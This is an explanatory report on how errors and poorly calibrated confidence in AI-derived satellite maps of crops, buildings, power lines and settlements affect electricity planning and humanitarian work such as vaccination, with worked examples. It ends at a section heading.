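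The model classifies crops from three images taken over a growing season. The team ran it twice for the same year at each of eight sites, once with images from the growing season and once with images that did not match the season. The table shows five of these sites.

| Site | Accuracy, in season | Accuracy, off season | Calibration error, in season | Calibration error, off season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
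| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% | 36% | 0.004 | 0.401 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% | 10% | 0.027 | 0.463 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69% | 43% | 0.059 | 0.185 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56% | 53% | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43% | 19% | 0.187 | 0.423 |

In-season confidence scores were close to calibrated in Nebraska but poorly calibrated in Romania. Distance alone does not explain the difference, because the scores were well calibrated at the French site even though the model got almost half of it wrong. Low accuracy is much less dangerous when the confidence scores are also low, because users can see the problem.

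Off season, the confidence scores would have given users little warning of errors. In Urbana, average confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.57 while accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Across the eight sites, the model mislabelled between 12% and 51% of the area with a confidence of at least 0.5. In Kearney, it labelled 39% of the area "other" with an average confidence of 0.77, and almost none of those labels were right.

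Roofs do not change with the growing season, so this problem probably affects building detectors less. Clouds and blurred images affect both kinds of map. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on four sets of labelled satellite and aerial images, with and without simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and the calibration error was about 0.04. With cloud at the third of five levels, accuracy fell to 34%, all but one model had a calibration error above 0.2, and almost every model became overconfident.

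The team also tried the usual fix, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out images. They fitted it on clean images, as a mapmaker would probably have to, but it did not offset the effect of the damage. Users could not avoid the errors by discarding the least confident predictions either, because many wrong ones had high scores. A model's calibration on clean images barely predicted which model would be best calibrated under cloud.

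Simulated cloud is a milder change than moving to another country, so these results do not measure how building scores behave in a country such as Niger. They show that a calibration test on good images is weak evidence of calibration on bad ones. Mapmakers choosing a model may lack even that evidence, since Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration figures in any of 152 papers presenting image models of this kind.

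### Error ranges from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each prediction an error range based on places that someone has checked. Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, brought the method to satellite mapping. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any model. Suppose a map gives the building area in each cell, and a user wants ranges that contain the true area 90% of the time:

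1. Set aside 99 checked cells that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cells.
2. For each one, calculate the error, which is the difference between the mapped and true area, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n cells and a target of 90%, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For any new cell, add this error to the mapped value and subtract it.

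If the 90th smallest error is 120 square metres and the map shows 300 square metres in a new cell, the range for that cell is 180 to 420 square metres.

If the new cell comes from the same draw as the 99, its unknown error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 is therefore 90%. This guarantee holds however accurate the model is, but a less accurate model gets wider ranges.

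The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that, in practice, this means the new cell and the calibration cells must come from the same distribution. Cells drawn at random from the finished map meet this condition for other cells on that map. Labels from another country, or from places near a road, generally do not.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all cells. If villages are a tenth of the cells, ranges that contain the truth for 95% of town cells and 45% of village cells still meet the target:

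0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

In a village, a "90%" range would be wrong more often than right. The 90% average also no longer holds if the mix of places changes. In a district where half the cells are villages, the same ranges would contain the true value only 70% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure for any case where groups that are hard to predict are more common in use than in the calibration data.

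A mapmaker can calibrate towns and villages separately, but a random sample of 99 cells would include only about ten villages. With ten, the method has to base the 90% range for villages on the largest error, and with fewer than nine it cannot give a finite range. The mapmaker would therefore need to check extra villages.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found the same weakness in medicine. The guarantee failed once some classes became more common than in the calibration data, and the paper recommends collecting new calibration data for each new setting. For maps, this means a guarantee calibrated in neighbouring countries does not extend to a country with no checked cells.

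Another difficulty is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring cells to resemble each other. Sialelli and colleagues point out that 99 clustered cells carry less information than 99 scattered ones. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) uses this resemblance to help predict the error at a new place from known errors, which makes the ranges narrower and more stable. Its exact guarantee requires a correct model of how errors are related across space, and few mapmakers could be sure of having one. The method also includes a diagnostic that can flag regions where the ranges are likely to fail.

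For maps of categories, the method gives a set of possible labels. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) applied a localised version to satellite images from around the world with 62 land-use classes. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe. The typical set had about seven labels, which is of little use to a planner who needs to know whether a building is a school. The method used data from every continent, so the result does not show how well it would work in a region without data.

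The error range for a district can't be worked out from the ranges for single cells alone, because it also depends on how correlated the cells' errors are. Suppose each of 10,000 cells has a typical error of 50 square metres. If the errors were unrelated, most would cancel out, and the 95% margin on the total would be about 9,800 square metres. If every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.01, the margin would be about 98,500 square metres, ten times as wide. Sialelli and colleagues cite a study of forest biomass in New York State in which this kind of shared error outweighed every other source of uncertainty for most land parcels. The total therefore needs its own estimate, and the simplest way to get one is to check a random sample of places.

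### The area of applicability

Another approach is to mark the places where the model had nothing similar to learn from. Meyer and Pebesma proposed this in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), calling the remaining land the area of applicability. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the model's input variables on a common scale and give more weight to those that matter most to the model.
2. For each place on the map, measure how far its values are from those of the most similar training point. This is a distance between measurements, so two places a thousand kilometres apart can be close.
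3. Divide by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Exclude places whose index is above a cut-off. To set it, calculate the index of each training point against training points in other parts of the cross-validation split.

*waywiser* (2023) defines the cut-off as the 75th percentile of the training points' index values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30, the cut-off is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20, or 0.60. A place with an index of 0.8 would be outside the area.

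The calculation requires no checks on the ground, and a mapmaker can run it before making the map. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) used it on a 100-metre grid of the Carpathian Mountains to see how far a forest model could be used beyond its study area. The excluded areas can be large. *How reliable are remote sensing maps calibrated over large areas?* (2024) tested a related method on forest maps and found that more than half of a regional model's predictions in the area examined were outside the range of its training data.

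Inside the area of applicability, the mapmaker assumes that the cross-validated error applies (*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, 2024), so flawed cross-validation makes the error estimate there unreliable. How the data are split also changes the area's boundary. Under a blocked split, each training point's nearest match in the other folds is less similar, so the cut-off for dissimilarity rises and more of the map falls inside the area, though with a larger estimated error.

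A single unusual training point can also bring a whole region inside the area of applicability. The CAST software now counts how many training points are similar to each place, which exposes this problem. A more basic problem remains, because places can look alike in satellite images and still differ on the ground. A round thatched roof may cover a home in one country and a grain store in another, and the dissimilarity index would be low in both.

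The method is also harder to apply to building detectors, which read raw pixels and have no short list of input variables. A mapmaker could instead compare images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. *OT on the Map* (2026) does something similar, shading a world map by each place's distance from a chosen country, measured in both image features and location. These distances predicted well how models performed elsewhere, but the map only ranks places by risk and does not give an error rate for any of them.

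### Models that agree and are wrong

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often with different random starting points. Where their answers differ, the map is probably less reliable. The main practical drawback is the extra computation. Sialelli and colleagues describe an ensemble for a global map of tree height that required running the model over the whole planet ten times.

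The main objection to treating agreement between models as evidence is that the models usually learn from the same labels. If those labels include no thatched houses, five models may all give a thatched village scores of 0.03 to 0.06, wrongly indicating that it is empty. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the map is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to check a place. In Lehmann and colleagues' test, ensembles of five did not counteract the overconfidence caused by damaged images. Those ensembles varied only the last layer of each model, so a more varied group might do better.

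Kolluru and colleagues had more success with Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation. It runs one model many times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and measures how uncertain the averaged answer is. This uncertainty was higher off season at all eight sites, including the French one. But the team could compare two maps of the same place, which most users cannot do. The uncertainty was 0.68 for the good map of Urbana and 0.76 for the bad map of Kearney, so a user who saw only one of these values could easily misjudge the map.

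### What the products disclose

The table compares three building products with WorldCereal. The details for Microsoft and Ecopia come mostly from Chamberlain and colleagues' review and describe the data as of January 2023, except for Microsoft's scores and image dates, which are from 2026.

| Product | Confidence scores | Image dates | File of areas covered | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
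| Google Open Buildings | One per building, 0.65 or higher | None per building | No | Cut-offs for three precision levels in each tile; recall only on test images |
| Microsoft footprints | Missing for about three-quarters of buildings | Range of years | Yes | Model test results |
| Ecopia | None | One per building | No | None that Chamberlain and colleagues knew of |
| WorldCereal cropland | One per pixel | 2021 season | Not needed for a global map | Precision and recall from a random sample |

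Of the three building products, only Google's has confidence scores, only Ecopia's has dates, and only Microsoft's has a coverage file. A user would need all three to tell a false detection from an old image or an unprocessed area.

In their guidance, Sialelli and colleagues ask mapmakers to describe how they chose and labelled the places they checked, give every accuracy figure a margin of error, and report how often their error ranges contained the true value in each region. They also suggest a second map showing where the uncertainty estimates were tested directly, where the only test was on a similar region held back from training, and where there was no test.

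The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which coordinates space agencies, ranks validation in stages. The highest stage requires mapmakers to keep validating as they release updates. Sialelli and colleagues argue that this is feasible for global land-cover maps, citing a reference set of more than 21,000 sampled clusters that has been used to check several products. They also cite a requirement that omission and commission errors each stay below 15%. Someone applying this requirement to Open Buildings could use the 85% precision cut-off for commission errors, but would have no local figure for omissions.

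*A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues, 2026) sets out 25 criteria for environmental data, including that producers document sources of bias, provide a numerical measure of uncertainty, and list excluded data with the reasons. It sets no minimum quality because what matters differs from one use to another. The framework is meant mainly for people who train models, but planners need the same information.

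Google explains why it leaves out conflict zones but does not publish their boundaries, perhaps because it fears that doing so would draw attention to the people it wants to protect. A coverage file could mark every unprocessed place the same way, whether the cause was conflict or cloud cover. This would avoid most of that risk and still keep users from mistaking gaps in the data for empty land.

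### A useful statement for one district

A mapmaker who had checked 1,000 random cells in the earlier district could publish something like this:

> This map shows 100-metre cells that contained at least one building in satellite images from March 2023 to January 2025. It covers 1,000,000 cells and leaves places with no clear image blank; a separate file lists them. The map marks 20,000 cells as built, but the real number is probably between 22,000 and 38,000, with a best estimate of 27,800. This estimate comes from 1,000 randomly chosen cells, which two people examined in sharper images from the same period. About nine in ten marked cells contain a building. The map includes roughly two-thirds of all built cells, though the share could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. Checkers found only seven missed cells, too few to show what kinds of settlement the map misses most. The map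 is suitable for planning a survey and, with the range above, for estimating the district's built area. A blank cell does not prove that nobody lives there.

The map's count of 20,000 falls outside the range, which an average confidence score would not show. The range also does not account for the checkers' mistakes, so if they missed thatched houses, the real number could be even higher.

The statement would be misleading for smaller areas. If the district had 20 equal wards, each would contain about 50 of the checked cells. The seven missed cells could lie in at most seven wards, so the map would appear to have no omissions in at least 13. Applying the district's two-thirds figure to every ward would be just as unsafe, because the misses may be concentrated in a few remote wards. A health worker planning for one ward would need extra checks there.

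## What map errors do to electricity planning

About 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, 563 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Tracking SDG7's *Access to Electricity*. A government can reach them by extending the grid, building a mini-grid for each village or giving each home a solar panel and battery. The cheapest choice depends largely on how many people live in a place and how far it is from a power line, and planners often get both figures from AI-derived maps.

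### How planning models use the maps

A least-cost electrification model compares the three options for every settlement in a country. One of the most widely used is OnSSET, a free tool behind the Global Electrification Platform, a public set of national scenarios from the World Bank and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Sahlberg, Korkovelos and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to detail*, describe how it works:

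1. Group buildings into settlements. The team used Google's Open Buildings and put buildings up to 200 metres apart in the same settlement.
2. Record each settlement's population, its distance from the nearest known line or transformer, and its brightness at night.
3. Mark a settlement as already electrified if it is near a line and visibly lit.
4. Estimate how much electricity its people will need by the target year.
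5. Find the cheaper off-grid option, home solar or a mini-grid.
6. Extend the grid wherever that costs less than the off-grid option, then repeat from the newly connected settlements until no others qualify.

The model compares systems by their cost per unit of electricity. It divides the cost of building and running a system over its life by the electricity the system supplies, giving less weight to later years in both totals.

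Map errors can affect nearly every step of electricity planning. A false power line makes a village look closer to the grid than it is. If a mine also lights up the area, the model may treat the village as electrified and leave it out of the plan. Sahlberg and colleagues assumed that every building is a household, so a grain store counts as a home and merged building outlines lower the household count.

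A single missed house can split a village in two. If houses stand 150 metres apart along a road and the map omits one, the gap becomes 300 metres and the model groups the houses into two settlements. It evaluates each settlement separately, so two halves that together would justify a power line may both end up without one.

### When a village gets the wrong system

In a simplified version of the model, the grid is the cheaper choice up to this distance:

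Limit = (homes × saving per home) / cost of the line per km

The saving is how much less it costs to supply a home from the grid than from a mini-grid, not counting the line to the village. Sahlberg and colleagues put a medium-voltage line at $7,000 per km, a solar mini-grid at $2,950 per kW and grid power at $0.10 per kWh. Suppose each home uses 803 kWh a year, the rural figure in Imasiku, Ireland and Hughes (2025), *Optimizing Spatial Input Data for Techno-Economic Modeling of Least-Cost Electrification Pathways*. If solar panels average 20% of their rated output, a mini-grid needs about 0.48 kW per home, which costs about $1,420. The same electricity from the grid costs about $900 over 20 years at an 8% discount rate, so the saving is roughly $500 per home.

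The table shows the limit for a village of 100 homes and for the same village if the map shows only 60 of them. The last column uses a hypothetical line cost of $20,000 per km because a line through forest or across a river could cost far more than the average.

| Homes on the map | Limit at $7,000 per km | Limit at $20,000 per km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 km | 2.5 km |
| 60 | 4.3 km | 1.5 km |

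If a grid line costs $7,000 per km, a village 6 km from the grid should get a line, but the model would give it a mini-grid. At $20,000 per km, the same would happen to a village 2 km away. The mini-grid would also be too small, because the model would size it for 60 homes.

Choosing the wrong system costs little here. Connecting the village 6 km away would take a $42,000 line and save $50,000, so choosing the mini-grid wastes $8,000, or $80 per home. The waste is largest for a village just beyond 4.3 km, at about $200 per home, and is small near the distance at which the two systems cost the same.

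False power lines can do much more damage. Suppose the map shows a line 1 km from the village, but the nearest real one is 20 km away. The model selects a grid connection and budgets $7,000 for the line, which would really cost $140,000. Excluding the line, a grid connection is $50,000 cheaper than a mini-grid, so following the plan would waste $90,000. A survey team would probably discover before construction that the mapped line doesn't exist, and the error would then cause a delay and require a new plan instead.

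Scaling the map's population to a census total can remove part of the undercount. If the map misses 40% of homes everywhere, scaling restores the right number in each village. If it misses 40% in thatched villages and 5% in towns, scaling assigns some of the villagers to the towns, and planners will choose the grid in the wrong places.

### What happened when researchers changed the maps

Imasiku and colleagues reran the Global Electrification Platform's plan for Zambia, covering 750,000 settlement clusters, with new maps of people and power lines. They kept the OnSSET version, costs and demand the same. The original clusters were made from Facebook's population layer, which marked rocks or trees in a national park as inhabited. The team replaced them with GRID3's settlements and newer population estimates. They also overlaid gridfinder's power line routes on OpenStreetMap and night-time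 lights, and removed many lines that did not appear to exist.

| Option | Change in people served | Change in investment |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | −650,000 (−4%) | −$297 million (about −9%) |
| Mini-grids | +106,000 (+10%) | +$33 million (about +9%) |
| Home solar | +544,000 (+7%) | +$261 million (+9%) |

Total investment differed by only 0.047%. About one person in forty changed system, nearly all from the grid to solar. These are net figures, so many more settlements could have switched, some in each direction.

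The tiny change in total cost does not mean that the old map was harmless, because each run calculates its costs as if its own map were correct. In the example of the false line, the model's estimated cost is $7,000 with the wrong map and $50,000 with the right one, a difference of $43,000, but following the wrong plan actually wastes $90,000. To measure the harm in Zambia, the team would have had to calculate what the old plan would cost with the corrected lines.

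Imasiku and colleagues attributed the shift to false lines, but they changed the grid and population maps at the same time, so they cannot separate the two effects. Removing false lines should only raise the total cost, because it takes away options that looked cheap. The total fell slightly, so the new population data probably lowered it. The team checked the lines against data from Zambia's energy regulator, but nobody seems to have visited a sample of the settlements or lines that changed. The team also wrote in the abstract that home solar is ten times cheaper than grid extension and saves almost $33 million. The results do not support this, and the $33 million is actually the extra spending on mini-grids.

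The way people are grouped into settlements can also affect electrification plans. In *The effects of population aggregation in geospatial electrification planning*, Khavari, Sahlberg and colleagues (2021) prepared 26 versions of the population data for each of Benin, Malawi and Namibia and ran 2,080 scenarios per country. They measured each input's influence with delta, which is 0 if the result is independent of the input and approaches 1 if the input largely determines the result. Depending on the country and the result, delta was 0.05 to 0.32 for the distance used to join people into clusters and 0.06 to 0.24 for the method of grouping. The team concluded that such studies "are not robust concerning the choice of population data".

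Delta does not measure how many people would get a different system, and here it mainly ranks choices about grouping, not missing or false buildings. Sahlberg and colleagues report that dividing a country into square cells instead of natural settlement shapes more often raised costs and the share of off-grid systems. A joining distance of 200 metres gave the lowest investment in two of the three countries, and distances above 400 metres gave the highest in all three.

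In their own experiment, Sahlberg and colleagues changed the planning model but kept the same maps, which gives a sense of scale for the effects of map errors. The experiment covered three provinces in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, more than 500 km from the nearest high-voltage line. The original model put 18% of people on small regional grids, 62% on mini-grids and 20% on home solar. The table compares the changes from these shares, in percentage points of the population, with those for Zambia.

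| What changed | Grid | Mini-grids | Home solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia: new maps of people and lines | about −3 | under +1 | about +2 |
| DRC: more detailed model of lines, village networks and mini-grids | −4.6 | +5.5 | −0.9 |
| DRC: more detailed mini-grid model with another set of component prices | −6.3 | +9.2 | −2.9 |
| DRC: maximum line length raised from 50 to 100 km | about +20 | Not reported | Not reported |

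The Zambian shifts look small partly because the population includes people who already have grid power, while almost everyone in the Congolese provinces lacks it. Even so, one assumption about how far a line can run changed the result for far more people than Zambia's new maps did. In the worked example, reducing each home's demand from 803 to 219 kWh a year would lower the limit for 100 homes from 7.1 km to about 2 km, a bigger change than overlooking 40 homes would cause.

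Published scenarios often vary assumptions such as demand and cost, but not the map. Jaegal's *Somalia* presents World Bank scenarios with different roll-out plans, demand levels, fuel and solar costs, and grid limits, but none with a different map of where people live. A planner who sees the same recommendation in every scenario could conclude that it is robust, even though all the scenarios share the same map's omissions.

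### Counting people without power from space

Planners also use satellites to find out who lacks electricity now. *Lost in the dark* (Min, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 1.18 billion people in developing countries live in places where satellites detect no sign of electricity use. The official count of people without access at the time was 733 million.

The estimate comes from the High Resolution Electricity Access project (HREA). The United Nations Development Programme's methodological note *Mapping electricity access from space* explains the method. For each year, HREA fits a statistical model of how bright uninhabited land looks on different nights, given the moonlight, month, time and type of land. The model then predicts how bright each settlement would be if nobody there used electricity. HREA counts a settlement as electrified if it is so much brighter than predicted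 that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *Lost in the dark* used almost 3,000 nights of images and covered 115 countries.

UNDP compared HREA's estimates with 804 national figures from the World Bank, covering 104 countries in various years, and found a correlation of 0.87. For regions within countries, the correlation with household surveys was 0.82. HREA's rates differed from those of two surveys by an average of 8.4 to 10.6 percentage points, not much more than the 7.7 points by which the surveys differed from each other.

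Correlation cannot reveal a constant error. If the true rates in three countries were 40%, 60% and 80% and the satellite estimates were 25%, 45% and 65%, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was 15 points too low. UNDP also found that the line of best fit against the regional surveys was close to the line of exact agreement, which makes a large constant error less likely. But the estimates can match regional averages and still be wrong for many villages, and planners choose systems village by village.

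UNDP also compared HREA with its own machine-learning method. In Namibia, HREA's regional estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the survey and the other method's had 0.80, yet the correlation between the two methods was −0.80. These figures cannot all describe the same quantities for the same regions, because two sets of estimates that follow the survey that closely must have a correlation of at least 0.48 with each other. UNDP probably averaged the maps differently in the last comparison, so the negative figure is only weak evidence that the methods disagree.

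### Why the two totals differ

The official figure counts people without access to electricity, mostly from surveys that ask households whether they have it. The satellite figure of 1.18 billion counts people in settlements too dark to distinguish from empty land. It includes households with a connection they cannot use because of outages or high prices (Institute for Social Research, *New study finds more than one billion people worldwide live in energy*, 2024).

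| Household | Official count | Satellite count |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, but the village is usually dark | Has access | Energy-poor |
| Solar kit for lamps, phone and television | Usually has access | Probably energy-poor |
| No connection, in a brightly lit town | No access | Not energy-poor |

The difference of almost 450 million is therefore not the number of people the official count missed. Part of it may arise because some official figures put access to electricity higher than household surveys do. *Lost in the dark* reports that Ethiopia's access rate in 2016 was 42.9% in official figures and 25.6% in household surveys.

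The satellite total also depends on AI-derived settlement maps, since HREA takes population from Meta's layer and GHSL. If those maps place 500 people on a dark, uninhabited hillside, HREA will count 500 people as energy-poor. If they miss a dark hamlet, they will spread its share of the census total over other places, some of them lit, and HREA's count will be too low. UNDP reduces the first error by dropping GHSL cells with fewer than two people.

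Mini-grids are hard to detect by satellite, as the Rwandan and West African tests of night-time lights suggested. *A light in the dark* (Lyons-Galante, Sweetland and Karimzadeh, 2026) studied more than 700 mini-grids built between 2014 and 2023 in 20 African countries. It compared the change in brightness at each site after construction with the change over the same period at sites without a new mini-grid, and found no significant increase immediately after installation. It also checked two recent satellite-based maps of electricity access at known mini-grid sites, and found that one marked 9% of the sites as electrified and the other 37%.

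A planner using either map could send a second electricity project to villages that already have one. But mini-grids cannot account for much of the gap between the two totals. They served about 48 million people in 2024, according to Tracking SDG7, while small solar kits served about 449 million. Those kits mostly power a few indoor lights and appliances, so satellites probably miss far more people with solar kits than with mini-grids.

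The detection problem also complicates the finding that energy poverty is worst in remote, sparsely populated and rugged places. Such places probably do have less electricity, but they would also look darker than a town with the same share of connected homes. The Institute for Social Research reports that many energy-poor places lie next to existing networks, which suggests they could be cheap to connect. Someone would need to visit them to learn whether homes there lack a connection, have one they cannot afford, or use too little light for the satellite to detect.

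In January 2026, HREA announced a major update with a refined method, newer input data, more countries and estimates through 2025. The announcement does not revise the 1.18 billion figure, which is based on data ending in 2020. The official count has since fallen to 655 million, so subtracting it from 1.18 billion would mix figures from different years and exaggerate the gap. The update could also change past estimates, so the difference between an old and a new HREA figure is not a reliable measure of progress in electrification.

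### Estimates for single buildings

Newer models estimate electricity use for individual buildings. In 2024, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released such estimates for Ghana, Senegal and Uganda on a website called Open Energy Maps. According to IEA's *Africa's electricity access planners turn to geospatial mapping* (2024), they matched electricity-meter records from utilities to building footprints and satellite images, then trained a model to predict whether a building has power and how much it uses. The model's inputs include the building's satellite image and location, night-time lights, and data such as internet speeds.

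Planners can use the estimates as demand figures in a model such as OnSSET, instead of assuming one level of demand for a whole village. Energy for Growth Hub's *How We're Going to Track the Modern Energy Minimum* (2024) proposes using them to measure how many people reach 1,000 kWh a year, of which 300 kWh is for use at home. By September 2026, the Hub had also published *Tracking Poverty from Space, Building by Building*, in which Stephen Lee, whose doctoral work underlies the IEA's model, argues that this kind of AI could reshape how the world invests to end poverty.

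The makers check the estimates against meter data. In the IEA's tests, the model was over 80% accurate at identifying which buildings have electricity, and its demand estimates had 40% less error than those of common tools. Neither figure is enough for a planner, because marking every building as connected would also score well where most buildings have power, and a 40% reduction would still leave a large error if the common tools were very inaccurate.

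Meters exist only where the utility has customers. For a home without electricity, the model predicts how much the home would use once connected, and nobody can check that prediction until then. The homes that utilities connected first are probably richer and nearer to roads than those still waiting, so a model trained on connected homes may overestimate demand in unconnected ones. In the worked example, the grid's limit is proportional to demand as well as to the number of homes, so a demand estimate 40% too high would extend it from 7.1 to 10 km.

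Utilities could run a better test at little extra cost. Before connecting new villages, they could save the model's prediction for each building, then compare it with a year or two of meter readings. They would need to choose some of the villages at random, because if they connected the most promising ones first, the test would have the same bias as the training data.

### Whether an imperfect map is better than none

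Supporters of these maps argue that planners rarely have a better one. Without a map, planners have to send workers from village to village, rely on old records or fund the places they already know. *How High-Resolution Geospatial Data Unlocks Smarter Capital Deployment for Energy Access* (Ronoh, 2026) argues that investors and donors can use geospatial data to find projects and spend less on investigating each one. The arithmetic supports part of this argument, since miscounting homes near the limit costs little.

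The argument is weaker for false lines and for villages missing from the map. A construction crew will discover a false line, but nobody visits a village that is not in the plan. Omitting a village may not even appear as a cost. It makes the plan look better, because the estimated total cost falls and electrification still appears complete.

Researchers could test directly whether AI-derived maps improve electricity planning by surveying all the homes and power lines in a few districts and making three plans for each: one from the AI-derived maps, one from the records planners would otherwise have used, and one from the survey. They would then use the survey data to calculate what each plan would cost and how many homes it would leave without power. If the plan from the AI-derived maps came closer to the survey plan than the plan from the existing records did, the maps would have been useful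 in those districts despite their errors. The districts should include some with scattered thatched villages, because results from towns would favour the AI-derived maps. Rerunning a planning model with a second AI-derived map would not be an adequate test, since both maps may miss the same villages.

Until someone runs such a test, planners can spend a small survey budget where a map error would change the decision. In the worked example, missing 40% of a village's homes would change the choice of system only for villages between 4.3 and 7.1 km from the grid. Surveyors should confirm that the nearest mapped line exists before counting homes in those villages, because the distances depend on it.

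## What map errors do to humanitarian work

Aid workers use many of the same maps as electricity planners but have less time to check them. Planners can usually send surveyors before anyone builds a line, while aid workers often rely on the map to decide whom to visit at all. If it misses a hamlet, no vaccinators go there. If it shows a settlement that people have left, a team wastes a trip. If it shows the wrong number of buildings, a village gets too few or too many vaccine doses, tents or food parcels. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* reports that AI-derived settlement maps often disagree about where people live, but that aid organisations and governments are already experimenting with them in their programmes.

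### From buildings to people

The Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed a census in 1984, and later estimates of its population range from 73.7 to 103.5 million (Boo, Darin and colleagues, 2025, *Tackling public health data gaps through Bayesian high-resolution population estimation*). To get newer figures, researchers count everyone in a sample of small areas, divide the total by the number of buildings a map shows there, and apply that ratio to the buildings on the rest of the map.

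Suppose a district has 10,000 houses with five people in each, and the map finds most metal roofs but few thatched ones.

| Place | Real houses | Houses on the map | Real people | Estimated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 6,000 | 5,700 | 30,000 | 35,185 |
| Metal-roofed villages | 2,000 | 1,800 | 10,000 | 11,111 |
| Thatched villages | 2,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 3,704 |
| District | 10,000 | 8,100 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

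If the sample represents the district well, the researchers find 50,000 / 8,100 = 6.17 people per mapped house. The ratio is above five because it makes up for the missing houses, so the district total is right. But the thatched villages get little more than a third of their real population. A thatched village with 100 houses and 500 people would have 30 houses on the map and an estimated population of 185. If one person in five is under five years old, vaccinators would bring 37 doses for 100 children.

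Using separate ratios for town and countryside would correct the town's figure, but the village figures would still be wrong, with 15,000 people assigned to the metal-roofed villages and 5,000 to the thatched ones. A village missing from the map would be assigned no people, whatever the ratio.

Real models are more refined but share this weakness. *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (Boo, Darin and colleagues, 2022) modelled the population of five western provinces of the DRC from the area of building footprints, with separate densities for towns and countryside. On survey areas held back from the model, the average bias was about 3%, but the typical error for a single area was 29%. The study also dropped 14 of its 926 survey areas because the map showed no buildings there. The model multiplies density by footprint area, so it would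 have predicted that nobody lived in those 14 areas, and the accuracy figures leave out this kind of error.

The 2025 model for Kasaï-Oriental province accounts for errors in the building map by comparing it with buildings that field teams counted in 213 areas. It estimates the province's population at 4.1 million, with a range of 3.4 to 4.8 million. For one small health area, the estimate is 10,949 people, with a range of 5,026 to 21,289. The team suggests allocating vaccine by the upper end of each range, which would nearly double the supply for that area. Doing so everywhere would require more doses than the upper estimate for the whole province implies, because the areas are unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once. The team counted people in 2021 but used a 2024 building map, so if villages grew in between, the estimate for 2024 is probably too low.

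Population grids based on a settlement map have a similar error, as the dam-resettlement records suggested. According to *Gridded population survey sampling*, a review of the field, they are likely to put too few people in the countryside and too many in towns. Grids that spread people over all land, inhabited or not, probably have the opposite error.

### Finding inhabited villages in Borno

In 2016, a year after Nigeria came off the list of countries with endemic polio, doctors found four cases in Borno State. The armed group Boko Haram controlled much of the state, and vaccinators had been unable to reach more than half of its settlements. *Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress* (Higgins, Adamu and colleagues, 2019) reports that officials had assumed too few people remained in those areas for the virus to keep spreading. Genetic evidence showed that the virus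 had spread there undetected for about five years. Officials made this mistake without an AI map, but it shows what can happen when a health programme treats inhabited places as empty.

The programme then did not know which inaccessible settlements were inhabited, and visiting all of them was dangerous. Its list of settlements came mostly from a machine-learning algorithm that had detected buildings in satellite images. Four analysts examined recent images of all 11,927 settlements in the affected areas. They marked a settlement as abandoned if grass had grown over its paths and courtyards after the rainy season. They marked 3,203 as abandoned, including 1,892 that were completely destroyed.

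Security personnel supporting the vaccinators recorded whether they found people in 1,631 of the settlements in 2017.

| Analysts' judgement | People found | Nobody found |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited or partly abandoned | 1,064 | 186 |
| Abandoned | 70 | 311 |

Precision was 85% and recall 94%, but 70 of the 381 settlements marked as abandoned (18%) had people in them. The rate may differ for the other settlements marked as abandoned, because the personnel did not visit a random sample and some people may have moved after the satellite took the images. The check covered only settlements already on the list, so it could not find any that the original algorithm had missed.

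In the first round of visits to inaccessible settlements, 64% of the settlements visited were empty. In the second round, after planners began using the analysts' judgements of the images, 32% were empty. There was no comparison group, and teams may also have learned from the first round, but the images probably account for much of a drop this large.

The same method can make the number of unreached children look smaller when it misses a village. Higgins and colleagues estimated that the number of young children whom vaccinators had not reached fell from 337,411 in 2016 to 157,256 in 2017. About 53,000 of that drop were children from abandoned villages, whom the team assumed had moved to places that vaccinators could reach. If the analysts wrongly marked an inhabited village as abandoned, they counted its children as reached without anyone visiting them. The same doubt applies to a later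 fall, from 102,000 in May 2018 to 71,000. In *Conclusions of the African Regional GIS Summit (2019)*, a World Health Organization official credited that fall to updated satellite images.

### Whether better maps raised vaccination coverage

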